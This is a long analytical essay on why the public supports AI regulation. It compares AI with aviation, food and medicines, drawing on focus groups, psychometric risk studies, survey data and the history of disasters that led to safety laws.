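Some participants want to be able to understand and challenge decisions made with AI, which has no close equivalent in product safety. In one British study in the Ada Lovelace Institute's review, researchers described an AI system that looks for tax fraud. One participant wanted to know why it might flag them, so that they could "clear my name". Flora, an employment lawyer in the *UK Compass* groups, said ordinary people had no reliable way to challenge an AI-assisted decision in court.

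Both worried about unfair decisions, whereas aircraft and food regulators mainly prevent physical harm. Someone wrongly rejected for a job by software needs an explanation and a way to appeal, and safety testing before release provides neither. People who tell pollsters they want AI regulated may therefore have in mind something like an ombudsman as well as a safety regulator.

### Products that change after release

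Testing before release is weaker evidence of safety for AI than for a medicine, because a medicine's ingredients should stay the same from year to year, while an AI company may update its model within weeks. Even an unchanged model can perform worse in one hospital than in another because the patients and working methods differ.

Companies and health professionals state this objection most clearly. At a meeting with the trade association techUK, eight organisations, mostly AI healthcare companies, told the National Commission that existing rules are designed for products that don't change. They thought the Yellow Card scheme, which doctors and patients use to report side effects, suited AI poorly. In separate discussions, 117 people from healthcare organisations complained that safety oversight was too often a one-off exercise.

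The professionals largely agreed with companies that the old rules are outdated, a claim companies have an obvious interest in making. People who agree that the rules fit AI badly can still want opposite changes. In the commission's public consultation, which drew 761 responses, 77% of patients and members of the public called the current framework too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive.

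In the workshops, members of the public dealt with the problem by asking for continuous monitoring. They rejected the idea that approval is enough, but not the comparison with medicines, since regulators also monitor medicines after approving them.

Participants also objected to treating AI as a single thing. Rory, who runs a children's mental-health service in Scotland, was "cautiously optimistic" about AI in cancer imaging and "horrified" by AI on TikTok. A member of the Citizens' Biometrics Council found biometric technology uncontroversial for withdrawing money from a bank, but not for police surveillance in the street.

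Drug regulators can deal with drugs that have several uses because they approve each drug for stated purposes. The same method would work for software that reads eye scans. It would be much harder to apply to a general chatbot because, as Helen's trainee showed, nobody can list everything people will do with it.

### Whether people notice the regulator

People may accept older safety rules because they never notice them. Air travel fits this explanation fairly well. US law requires every airliner to display its airworthiness certificate by the cabin or cockpit entrance, where passengers or crew can read it, but most passengers probably walk past without looking.

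The evidence for food is similar. Julie Henderson and colleagues interviewed Australians about the food supply for a 2012 study and summed up their attitude as "innocent until proven guilty". The interviewees assumed food was safe unless something gave them a reason to doubt it.

Medicines fit less well, because many people know that a regulator approves them but misunderstand what approval means. In a US survey that Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin published in 2011, 39% wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% wrongly believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Some of their acceptance may come from thinking the regulator is stricter than it is.

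Inspectors score restaurants' hygiene from 0 to 5. Businesses in Wales and Northern Ireland must display the score, usually on a sticker by the door, while those in England can choose whether to show it. In the Food Standards Agency's surveys, most people want every business to have to display its score, which suggests that public acceptance of regulation doesn't depend on keeping it out of sight.

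Britain's AI Security Institute is little known, and people with an opinion of it are more often unfavourable than favourable. In the *UK Compass* survey, 54% had no opinion of it and its net rating was −8, which implies that about 19% were favourable and 27% unfavourable. "Independent regulators" scored +26, the highest of any institution in the survey. The comparison is a little unfair, because independent regulators are an attractive general idea, while the institute is a government unit without statutory powers. The focus groups asked for more visible oversight, such as Gary's labels.

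Acceptance is therefore more likely to make regulation invisible than to result from its invisibility. People who already feel safe have little reason to think about who inspected the aircraft or the kitchen, while those who feel uneasy about AI want to see that someone is in charge.

### Small groups and interested organisers

These discussions are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many people share them. Even a vote among 30 randomly selected jurors would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Real juries consist of people who accepted the invitation, and one persuasive member can sway the rest. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) describes a larger panel of about 150 randomly selected Europeans, but AI was one of many topics.

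The question organisers set also influences the outcome. The Australian jury's question included the words "if any", which allowed its members to reject diagnostic AI altogether. The Health Foundation asked what the aims of regulation should be and which safeguards would build confidence, so its participants discussed how to regulate AI in healthcare more than whether to. Members of the commission helped to design those workshops and could attend as observers. Participants may have been less willing to call for a ban, or for no new rules, in front of the people who would write the recommendations.

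Some organisers have their own policy aims. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in an opinion piece that AI should be "safe before sale" (Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*). The institute also supports Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. In *UK Compass*, the lead author moderated the focus groups and analysed the transcripts, and the study also advises campaigners on how to win support for AI rules.

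An organiser's aims matter most when participants are reacting to a prepared message. Rory said the power to switch systems off was "missing at the moment" in response to a message proposing that power. Comments from Margaret, a retiree, are better evidence of what people want without prompting, because the study reports that people in her group raised the idea of a regulator themselves. She didn't trust the government to regulate AI on its own, and wanted it to bring in experts and "give them the power to act for us".

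## Whether AI feels more dangerous: dread, unfamiliarity and perceived benefit

Many people may want AI regulated partly because it feels dangerous to them. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that public demand for controlling a hazard depends on how frightening and poorly understood it seems, and only partly on how many people it kills. This theory helps explain why some Americans want tighter limits on AI than others do. It is worse at explaining why people want more new rules for drug companies than for airlines, so it may not explain why AI ranks above both.

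### Two ways to measure acceptable risk

Research on acceptable risk began by studying people's behaviour. In 1969 the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* that societies reach an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its risks by trial and error. If so, researchers can infer which risks are acceptable from accident records and economic data, without surveying people.

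*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a review from the early 1980s by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, describes two conclusions Starr drew from such data. The first is that the acceptable risk of an activity rises roughly with the cube of its benefit, so people accept about eight times the risk from an activity that is twice as beneficial. The second is that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from something they choose to do, such as skiing, than from something they can't easily avoid, such as food preservatives.

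Starr also proposed a ceiling for the risk from nuclear power, equal to the risks of ordinary life. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* gives it as about 100 deaths a year per million people. If all Americans faced that risk, about 34,000 would die each year, nearly as many as die on the roads. The public would probably not accept a nuclear industry that killed that many people, which suggests that people don't treat all deaths alike.

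Starr's method assumes that people have accepted the risks they live with. But they may not know about a risk, or may have no way to reduce it. The method also needs a long record of a technology's use, so it is of little help with AI yet.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked people directly to rate the qualities of technologies, then used the ratings to explain how risky each technology seemed. This approach is called the psychometric paradigm. In their 1978 study, 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group, judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power.

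Some participants judged only the benefits to society and others only the risk of death. They ranked the 30 items, gave the lowest a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky or beneficial. Everyone then decided whether each item's current risk was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gives the acceptable risk. If an item scores 50 for risk and people want it five times safer, its acceptable risk is 10.

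In 1978, people judged that an item should be safer in half of cases, that its risk was acceptable in 40%, and that it could be riskier in 10%. The riskier an item seemed, the more people wanted its risk reduced, with a correlation of 0.75 in one group and 0.66 in the other (1 would be a perfect match). People also accepted somewhat more risk from more beneficial items, as Starr had claimed, but the correlations were only 0.42 and 0.31.

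The researchers then checked whether "risk" simply meant deaths. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), they compared risk ratings with the best estimates of annual deaths, which they could find for 25 of the 30 items. Experts' ratings followed these estimates closely, but those of the League members, students and local club members followed them only moderately.

Nuclear power showed the difference most clearly. League members and students ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, though it killed few people in a normal year. When the researchers asked about a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official reactor study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

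People who fear AI may likewise be thinking about a disastrous year rather than an average one, which doesn't make them wrong. Engineers could calculate a worst case for a reactor, but experts disagree widely about the worst case for AI, so the public's fears can't be checked against an accepted death toll.

### Dread risk and unknown risk

Participants in the 1978 study also rated every item on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes immediately or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how far skill can prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether it inspires gut-level dread, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

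Many of these ratings rise and fall together. For example, hazards that kill many people at once also tend to inspire dread, and new hazards tend to be poorly understood. Factor analysis, which finds such clusters and replaces each with a single score, reduced the nine scales to two main dimensions. One, dread risk, combines catastrophe, likely death and gut-level fear. The other, unknown risk, combines newness, delayed effects and poor understanding, and in 1978 also included exposure that people hadn't chosen.

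Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online in August 2013 with 75 Americans. People ranked the 30 items in much the same order as before, with correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Two dimensions still accounted for the ratings, though control and voluntariness now contributed more to dread.

Their list included commercial aviation, food preservatives and prescription antibiotics. Aviation scored 4.49 out of 7 for gut-level dread, behind only nuclear power and surgery. It scored 6.00 for killing many people at once, the highest score of all. Preservatives and antibiotics inspired little dread (2.44 and 2.29).

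The rough dread and unknown scores below are calculated from Fox-Glassman and Weber's averages. Aviation's catastrophe rating, for example, is 6.00. The average across the 30 items is 3.19, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the items spread) of 1.13, so aviation is 2.5 standard deviations above average. The dread score is the mean of three such figures, for catastrophe, gut-level dread and likely death. The unknown score is the mean of four, for newness, delay, poor understanding by science and poor understanding by the people exposed.

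| | Perceived benefit | Perceived risk | Times safer it should be | Rough dread score | Rough unknown score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial aviation | 51 | 34 | 0.7–0.8 | +1.9 | −0.6 |
| Food preservatives | 41 | 17 | 1.1–1.4 | −0.6 | +1.7 |
| Prescription antibiotics | 62 | 20 | 1.5–2.3 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| Nuclear power | 58 | 64 | 2.5–2.7 | +2.3 | +0.9 |

The three older industries feel dangerous in different ways. People dread plane crashes but think they understand the risk. Preservatives and antibiotics frighten few people, but seem relatively new and poorly understood by consumers. However, the scores only compare each item with the other 29, and participants thought science understood the risks of all 30 fairly well.

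Unfamiliarity can matter even for foods that scientists agree are safe to eat, such as genetically modified foods. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) cites a survey in which only 19% of Americans thought scientists understood the health effects of these foods very well.

### Whether dread predicts demand for rules

Slovic and colleagues found that dread was the dimension of perceived risk that mattered most for regulation. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted its risk reduced and strict rules imposed to reduce it. Slovic repeated this finding in an influential 1987 article in *Science*.

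Dread alone doesn't determine how much new regulation people want. Flying evokes more dread than medicines do, but in the 2013 study people thought flying was safer than it needed to be and wanted antibiotics to be about twice as safe. YouGov's polls also show more demand for new rules for drug companies than for airlines.

A defender of the theory can plausibly reply that passengers want very strict rules for aircraft, and ask for few new ones because strict rules already exist. But this reply weakens the theory as an explanation for AI's lead in the polls, because it implies that dread would lead people to ask for more AI regulation only if they also believed existing rules were too weak.

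In the 2013 study, the correlation between how risky an item seemed and how much safer people wanted it to be had fallen to 0.25 in one group and 0.19 in the other, too low to distinguish from zero. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, at 77, but people on average wanted almost no change. Fox-Glassman and Weber took this to mean that people found the current risk acceptable.

That reading may be wrong, because the study used geometric means, which can hide disagreement. If half the participants wanted handguns to be four times safer and the other half would have accepted four times the risk, the geometric mean would be √(4 × ¼) = 1, the same as if everyone had wanted no change. Some other averages are odd too. Participants who had judged risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer, which suggests that some of them misunderstood the question or typed extreme numbers. With so few participants,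 the study is better evidence of how people rank risks than of how much safety they want.

Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky made a broader objection in 1982, arguing that the psychometric approach ignores the social processes that lead a society to fear some hazards and overlook others. Results also depend on the method. When researchers asked people how similar two hazards were, without supplying a list of qualities, people grouped homicide with war and terrorism, even though homicide was rated quite differently from them on the usual scales. Slovic and colleagues concluded that there is no single "cognitive map" of risk that everyone shares.

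### Where AI probably belongs

AI was not on the 1978 list, and the 2013 study used the same 30 items. The best way to compare AI with aircraft and medicines would be to have people rate all three on the same scales. More general surveys give an indirect idea of how people would rate AI.

Several answers in a US survey suggest that AI would score high on unknown risk. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults online in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Around 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have unintended harmful consequences. Only 22% agreed that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, can make the right decisions without human supervision.

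The evidence on dread is more mixed. The 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked Americans to respond to four statements about danger on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 4 is neutral. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, report these averages:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 3.86 |
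| Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally | 4.39 |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to people in the USA | 4.94 |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations | 5.07 |

Respondents leaned slightly towards disagreeing that extinction was likely, and were most worried about future generations. Slovic and colleagues found that hazards that seem to threaten future generations also tend to seem catastrophic, so this worry probably raises AI's dread score. But the extinction statement is harder to agree with than the other three because it says "likely" where they say "may", so someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% would disagree with it but might still be terrified of AI.

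An earlier survey suggests that potential catastrophe doesn't always dominate people's views of AI. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about 13 problems that AI might cause. Each person rated five of them on how likely they were to affect many people within ten years and how important it was for companies and governments to manage them. People gave the highest ratings to privacy, cyber attacks, surveillance and online manipulation. Another of the problems was a failure of AI in military or other critical systems that would kill at least 10% of humanity. People considered this less important to manage than AI making decisions against its users' values (the survey's example was physically harming people at work).

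Zhang and Dafoe think respondents gave the catastrophe less weight because it seemed unlikely. But even a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a tenth of the 2018 world population amounts to about 760,000 expected deaths. If people are especially sensitive to mass death, as the theory supposes, respondents should have ranked the catastrophe near the top. They may have found it too remote to take seriously, and AI has advanced so much since 2018 that they might answer differently now.

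It is hard to say whether the risks of AI are voluntary, because people encounter AI in different ways. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has chosen to use it, but a job applicant whose CV an employer screens with AI has not, and nobody can opt out of AI's effects on elections or war. If Starr was even roughly right about voluntary risks, people will tolerate much less danger from AI that others use on them than from AI they use themselves.

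In public perception, AI is probably closer to nuclear power than to antibiotics or airliners, with a high score for unknown risk and at least moderate dread. This would fit the strong demand for AI rules, but the comparison is a guess based on surveys that used different scales.

### Perceived benefit

People can accept a hazard that frightens them if they think it is useful enough. Antibiotics had the fourth-highest benefit score in the 2013 study, and aviation also scored above average. AI's benefits seem less certain to the public.

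Eom and colleagues asked how risky and how beneficial AI would be for society, for the average American and for the respondent. The figures below are the shares who chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale:

| | Risky | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| For society | 48.6% | 25.5% |
| For the average American | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| For me personally | 24.1% | 25.3% |

People saw about as much benefit as risk from AI for themselves, but nearly twice as many saw high risk for society as saw high benefit. They may therefore want AI regulated more out of concern for others than out of fear for themselves. Air travel is different, since the people who benefit from a flight are mostly the people who would die in a crash.

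Democrats (49%), independents (50%) and Republicans (47%) were almost equally likely to see high risk for society, so perceived danger is unlikely to explain why Democrats have been keener than Republicans on new AI rules.

Seeing AI as risky did not mean rejecting it. In the same survey, 61% supported research that involves AI, and half disagreed with the view that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits. Adults aged 26 to 35 were the most likely to see high benefits for society (31%), but 53% of them also saw high risks, more than in either of the older groups. An early psychometric study that Slovic and colleagues describe found that some people assume a beneficial activity must be fairly safe, while others readily see an activity as both useful and dangerous. People with the second attitude would naturally want a technology regulated but not banned.

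Perceived benefit may matter more than perceived risk to how much people value AI. Philipp Brauner and colleagues had 1,100 people in Germany rate 71 statements about what AI might do in future. Together, perceived risk and benefit accounted for nearly all the differences in how much people valued these developments, and benefit was more strongly related to value than risk was. But the study compared possible uses of AI with one another, not with aircraft or medicines, and how much people value a technology doesn't show whether they would accept rules for it.

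### Perceived risk and support for slowing or banning AI

The AIMS survey tests more directly whether people who see AI as more dangerous are also more likely to support restrictions. Between May and July 2023, it surveyed 1,099 American adults, recruited from several online panels to match census figures for age, sex, income, education, ethnicity and region. Bullock and colleagues averaged responses to the four statements about danger to measure perceived risk. They also measured trust in government, in AI companies and in AI itself.

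They then tried to predict support for slowing AI development, through public campaigns or government regulation, and for banning some advanced AI, including systems smarter than humans and the data centres large enough to train them. Average support was 4.8 out of 7 for slowing development and 4.7 for bans.

Demographic traits, political views and exposure to AI explained only 8% of the variation in people's support for slowing AI down, and 6% for bans. Adding the three kinds of trust raised these figures to 28% and 20%. Adding perceived risk raised both to 46%.

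The figures below show how much support changes, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and everything else in the model stays the same:

| Predictor | Slowing AI down | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in AI | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05* |

\* Too small to distinguish from zero.

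Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor. When it was one standard deviation higher, or 1.6 points on the seven-point scale, support for slowing AI down was about 0.8 points higher and support for bans was about 1 point higher. In a seven-country experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw more risk in AI had a stronger preference for safety.

In a simple comparison, people who said they trusted governments with AI were less likely to support slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28). These people also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself, and that kind of trust goes with opposition to restrictions. Trust in government went with more support for slowing AI down only among people who had similar views on AI companies, AI itself and risk. Bullock and colleagues' main measure of trust in government also included two questions about whether governments have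 the power to regulate AI, which someone can believe without trusting them to do it well.

These results don't show that fear causes support for rules. Someone who already wants AI banned, perhaps because it threatens their job, has a reason to agree that it is harmful. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may also explain some of the relationship, although this is less of a problem because one of the six policy statements opposed regulation.

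The policies also differ from the safety regulation people accept in older industries, because none would set up a body to certify AI or test it before release.

The AIMS survey compares people, whereas the psychometric theory compares hazards. Americans who think AI is dangerous want more restrictions on it than Americans who don't. This doesn't show that Americans as a whole want more regulation of AI than of airlines because AI seems more dangerous than flying. People who fear flying may well want stricter aviation rules than other passengers do, but perceived danger could still have nothing to do with why the public wants more regulation of one industry than the other.

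### Familiarity with AI

So far, demand for AI regulation has risen as people have got used to AI. It should have fallen if they wanted regulation because AI is new and strange. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in mid-2023 to 34% in early 2025. Over much the same period, the share who wanted AI more regulated rose from 57% to 71% in YouGov's polls.

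People also wanted some kind of control over AI before most of them had used a chatbot. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, conducted more than four years before ChatGPT's release, 82% of Americans agreed that AI or robots should be carefully managed. That wording is mild and doesn't mention government, so the figure can't show whether demand for regulation has since grown or shrunk.

Familiarity alone doesn't easily explain the differences between age groups either. Young adults use AI the most. In Pew's 2025 survey, 58% of people under 30 had tried ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. Yet in Eom and colleagues' survey, 57% of people aged 18 to 25 saw high risks for society from AI, and the share fell with each older group, to 44% of those aged 65 and over. In 2018 the age gap ran the other way. Zhang and Dafoe found that older people were much more likely than younger ones to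 call the problems AI might cause very important. The two surveys asked different questions, but young people's early ease with AI doesn't seem to have lasted.

The AIMS survey asked how often people used AI systems and came across news or stories about AI. People with more of this exposure trusted AI more and were slightly less likely to support slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.21) or banning advanced forms of it (−0.12). When Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar levels of trust and perceived risk, the relationship between exposure and support almost disappeared, at −0.03 for slowing down and +0.01 for bans. The last two figures come from the version of the analysis that measured trust in government with a single question. The main version gives +0.16 for slowing down, but this is probably a misprint, since it is identical to the entry for trust in government.

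Combining use of AI with news about it is a weakness here, because the two may have opposite effects. Using a helpful chatbot could make AI seem safer, while reading about AI failures could make it seem more dangerous.

Defenders of the familiarity explanation can answer that a national trend doesn't show what happens to individuals. Suppose that in 2023 a fifth of Americans used AI, and that 45% of users and 60% of non-users wanted more regulation. The national figure would be 57%. If half the country used AI two years later, and demand had risen to 65% among users and 77% among non-users, the national figure would be 71%. Users would still be less likely than non-users to want more regulation, but something other than familiarity would have raised demand in both groups.

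Another possibility is that people who use AI learn its faults as well as its benefits. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 53% of respondents had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Using a chatbot every day also doesn't help people understand its long-term effects. People can know a product well without knowing its risks, as smokers did for decades, and each new AI model may bring new dangers.

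In their psychometric research, Slovic and colleagues found that dread mattered more than unfamiliarity to how strictly people wanted a hazard regulated. People could therefore get used to AI and still want strict rules if it continued to frighten them. Flying shows that a technology can become familiar and still be dreaded. To find out whether the same is happening with AI, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they start using it, measuring dread and unfamiliarity separately each time.

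## Disasters, track records and the growth of acceptance in older industries

A second possible explanation for public attitudes is that people accept safety rules for aircraft, food and medicines because the rules followed well-known disasters and then seemed to work, whereas AI has had no comparable disaster and has few binding rules. Disasters were only part of the reason for the older rules. Most of them sped up laws that someone had already proposed, and companies themselves asked for some of the earliest rules. It is harder to test whether people accept the rules because they seemed to work, since Americans have often told pollsters that flying was becoming more dangerous when official statistics showed it was becoming safer.

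### Food and medicines in the United States

American states greatly expanded their food laws in the late nineteenth century. People in growing cities were buying food from strangers, and new preservatives and sweeteners made it easier to sell them spoiled or fake food. According to Marc Law, an economist at the University of Vermont, some producers also wanted rules that would hurt their competitors. Dairy farmers supported restrictions on margarine, and local butchers supported meat inspection because it would hold back the large Midwestern packers.

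A general federal law took longer because these groups disagreed about what it should contain. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* then described conditions in the meat-packing plants, and Samuel Hopkins Adams wrote a magazine series about dangerous patent medicines. Congress passed the first national rules, the Pure Food and Drugs Act and a meat inspection law, in 1906, after these published exposés rather than after a single disaster.

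The 1906 act mainly required honest labels. Companies could sell a new medicine without testing it, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. By the early 1930s the FDA was campaigning for a stronger law. It exhibited harmful products that were legal to sell, including an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman. Makers of patent medicines fought back, and one warned newspapers that it would cancel all its advertising if the bill passed, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 Quotes*, a collection by campaigners for regulation. The bill sat in Congress for five years.

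In 1937 a Tennessee company, Massengill, dissolved a new drug called sulfanilamide in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze and sold it as a liquid medicine. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that the two sides had already resolved most of their arguments by 1937, so the deaths mainly hastened the vote. But the deaths also changed the bill. Marc Law points out that the 1938 act required companies to get approval before selling a new drug, which none of the earlier bills had done. Pre-market approval, which people now have in mind when they propose an "FDA for AI", is the clearest example of a disaster producing a new kind of rule.

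The link between disaster and law is weaker for the 1962 amendments, which made companies prove that a drug works as well as that it is safe. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings on drug prices in 1959. In the summer of 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused birth defects in thousands of babies in Europe, and Kefauver's bill revived. Proof that a sedative works would not have protected anyone from birth defects, and the 1938 act had already kept thalidomide off the American market while the FDA reviewed it. The amendments also gave the FDA more control over drug trials, which was more relevant to the disaster because the company applying to sell thalidomide had given tablets to about 20,000 American patients in what it described as trials.

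The drug industry opposed giving the FDA this role. In June 1962 Theodore Klumpp of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association told a House committee that having a central authority settle medical disagreements was how totalitarian systems worked, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962 Quotes*.

Historians write of a public outcry in both 1937 and 1962, but there is little polling on how many people wanted stricter drug approval. When Gallup asked about thalidomide in August 1962, its question was about Sherri Finkbine, a pregnant television presenter who had taken the drug and travelled to Sweden for an abortion. It found that 52% thought she had done the right thing and 32% thought she hadn't (Gallup, 2018).

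### Aviation before and after the Grand Canyon collision

Aviation companies asked for regulation before most Americans had ever flown. According to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 at the industry's urging, and the federal government began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under it. Many industry leaders believed that the public would not trust air travel without regulation, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission explains.

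By the 1950s the system for keeping aircraft apart was badly out of date. Controllers relied on pilots' radio reports and could locate a plane only to within about five miles. The United States had 127 midair collisions between 1948 and 1955, according to Time, but they killed 226 people in total, fewer than two per collision on average, and most attracted little attention. In January 1956 a group appointed by President Dwight Eisenhower warned that the risk of collisions had become critical.

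On June 30 a TWA airliner and a United airliner left Los Angeles three minutes apart. The TWA crew got permission to climb above the clouds and fly by sight, which took them to the same altitude as the United flight. No rule required anyone to tell the United crew. The planes collided over the Grand Canyon in good weather, killing all 128 people on board (Milner and Garonzik, *FAA's Silver Anniversary*, 1983).

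Congress first responded by providing more money to modernise the airways. The Secretary of Commerce had thought $5 million was enough. Funding rose to more than three times that amount the year after the crash, and to about $125 million the year after that.

A new agency took longer to create. Edward Curtis, an adviser Eisenhower had appointed months before the crash, proposed one in May 1957. Three more collisions in 1957 and 1958 killed 61 people. On May 21, 1958, the day after the last of them, Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill to create the Federal Aviation Agency, and Eisenhower signed it in August. Nobody could have designed the agency and found 33 co-sponsors overnight, so the last collision must have affected the bill's timing more than its content.

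### BSE and the Food Standards Agency

Britain's main food disaster developed slowly, as bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease, spread among cattle from the 1980s. Ministers insisted for years that beef was safe, then announced in March 1996 that BSE had probably caused a new human disease, variant CJD. According to a Health Foundation summary, an official inquiry later concluded that the government had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance had been a mistake and had left people feeling betrayed.

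BSE was one of a series of food scares. In the BMJ editorial *Food safety*, Godlee (1997) also mentioned salmonella in eggs, *E. coli* and pesticides, and argued that both the public and the industry needed an agency with clout. The Labour Party had already asked Professor Philip James to design one in March 1997, while it was still in opposition, and he delivered his plan to the new prime minister, Tony Blair, on May 8 (Food Law News, *Proposal for a Food Standards Agency*, 1997). The agency opened in April 2000.

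An early survey for Britain's Food Standards Agency, based on 3,153 interviews, found that 52% of people viewed the agency positively once they knew about it, according to Just Food. Its first chairman, John Krebs, wrote in Science in Parliament (2005) that it had begun to build confidence. His evidence included a 2003 study that found more public confidence in food safety in Britain than in five other European countries. But Krebs was judging his own work, and a comparison between countries in one year can't show that British confidence had risen, because Britons may have trusted their food more than other Europeans did even before BSE.

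### When a disaster leads to a law

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible disaster that draws public and political attention to a hazard. John Kingdon introduced the term in the 1980s. Thomas Birkland later defined a potential focusing event more narrowly, as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to politicians and the public at the same time. The Grand Canyon collision fits this definition well, but BSE fits it badly because the disease took about ten years to become a crisis.

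A disaster is more likely to lead to a law when the public can picture and sympathise with its victims, when it has a clear cause, so that someone can argue that the right policy would have prevented it, and when a proposal is ready, because attention fades before anyone can write one from scratch. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference draft, adds that even then change isn't guaranteed. Disasters can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but they don't create new policies by themselves.

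The need for a clear cause is especially strong in aviation. Roger Cobb and David Primo argue in *Plane Crashes and Public Policy* that passengers hand over control of their lives when the cabin door closes, so they need to know why a plane crashed. If the crash happened for a reason, someone can presumably prevent another like it.

These conditions don't guarantee a law. The woman blinded by eyelash dye was an identifiable victim of an obvious cause, and a bill was already before Congress, but it still took more than 100 deaths for Congress to pass it. Birkland also concedes that the theory only works in hindsight, because nobody can tell how much attention an event will attract until afterwards. This makes it easy to explain any law by pointing to an earlier disaster.

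Studying only the laws that passed also exaggerates how often disasters lead to new laws. If ten of a country's 100 serious accidents lead to new laws, a historian who starts from those laws will find a disaster behind every one and miss the 90 accidents that led to none. In aviation, most of the 127 midair collisions before 1956 led to no new laws.

The usual alternative to explaining regulation by tragedy, outcry and reform is capture theory, in which an industry obtains the regulation it wants, often to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Sin (2007) describe the two as rivals in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*. Neither explains every case. In 1926 the aviation industry got the rules it had asked for, but in 1962 drug companies got rules they had fought against.

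### Falling accident rates

Aviation rules may be uncontroversial simply because airliners now rarely crash. If so, public acceptance depends on decades of safe flights, and people have mostly forgotten the disasters that led to the rules.

People can't tell from their own flights whether flying has become safer. Suppose the chance of a fatal crash falls from one in a million flights to one in 30 million. For someone who takes 500 flights, the lifetime risk falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 60,000, and at either rate almost everyone lands safely every time. But the difference would be obvious in the news. With 9 million flights a year, about the American total in 1999, fatal crashes would fall from nine a year to about one every three years.

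The polls suggest that people often didn't notice the improvement. In 1987, 64% of Americans told Gallup that air travel had become less safe and only 5% that it had become safer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). In the same poll, 55% said the government had done too little about air safety, with little difference between Republicans (53%) and Democrats (57%). Two years later, a month after a United airliner crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, 63% said they had lost confidence in the airlines' safety and efficiency. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) noted that government statistics did not support the belief that flying had become less safe.

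Fear of flying also increased. The table shows the share of fliers who told Gallup that they were afraid at least some of the time:

| Date of poll | Afraid at least sometimes |
|---|---|
| 1983 | 33% |
| 1987 | 48% |
| 1989 | 45% |
| After the TWA 800 crash of July 1996 | 49% |
| November 1999 | About 53% |

Most of the increase came between 1983 and 1987. Gallup concluded that the 1996 explosion of TWA flight 800, which killed 230 people off Long Island, had not heightened travellers' concern. About one in five Americans told Gallup they were less likely to fly after that explosion, and the share was similar after each of two other crashes around the end of the 1990s. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it was 48%.

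A good safety record could still make people accept the rules without making them less afraid, since people can feel nervous on a plane and still believe it will arrive safely. In the 1989 poll, 73% thought flying was basically safe compared with other ways to travel, even though most had lost confidence in the airlines.

Most people still thought strict rules were necessary despite the low accident rate. In 1998, a year with no deaths on any major American airline, 65% of respondents to a Kaiser Family Foundation poll said a lot of regulation was necessary and 10% said little or none was, according to Cobb and Primo. They also cite a CBS News poll, taken days after the TWA explosion, in which 83% of regular fliers wanted more spending on airline safety even if tickets cost more. The Kaiser result is especially useful because it measures how much regulation people wanted, not whether they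 wanted more than they already had.

Disasters and track records probably affect acceptance at different stages. A crash can prompt Congress to pass a stalled safety bill. After years without crashes, opponents of the rules have little to complain about except cost, and each airline has its own reason to avoid a reputation for crashes.

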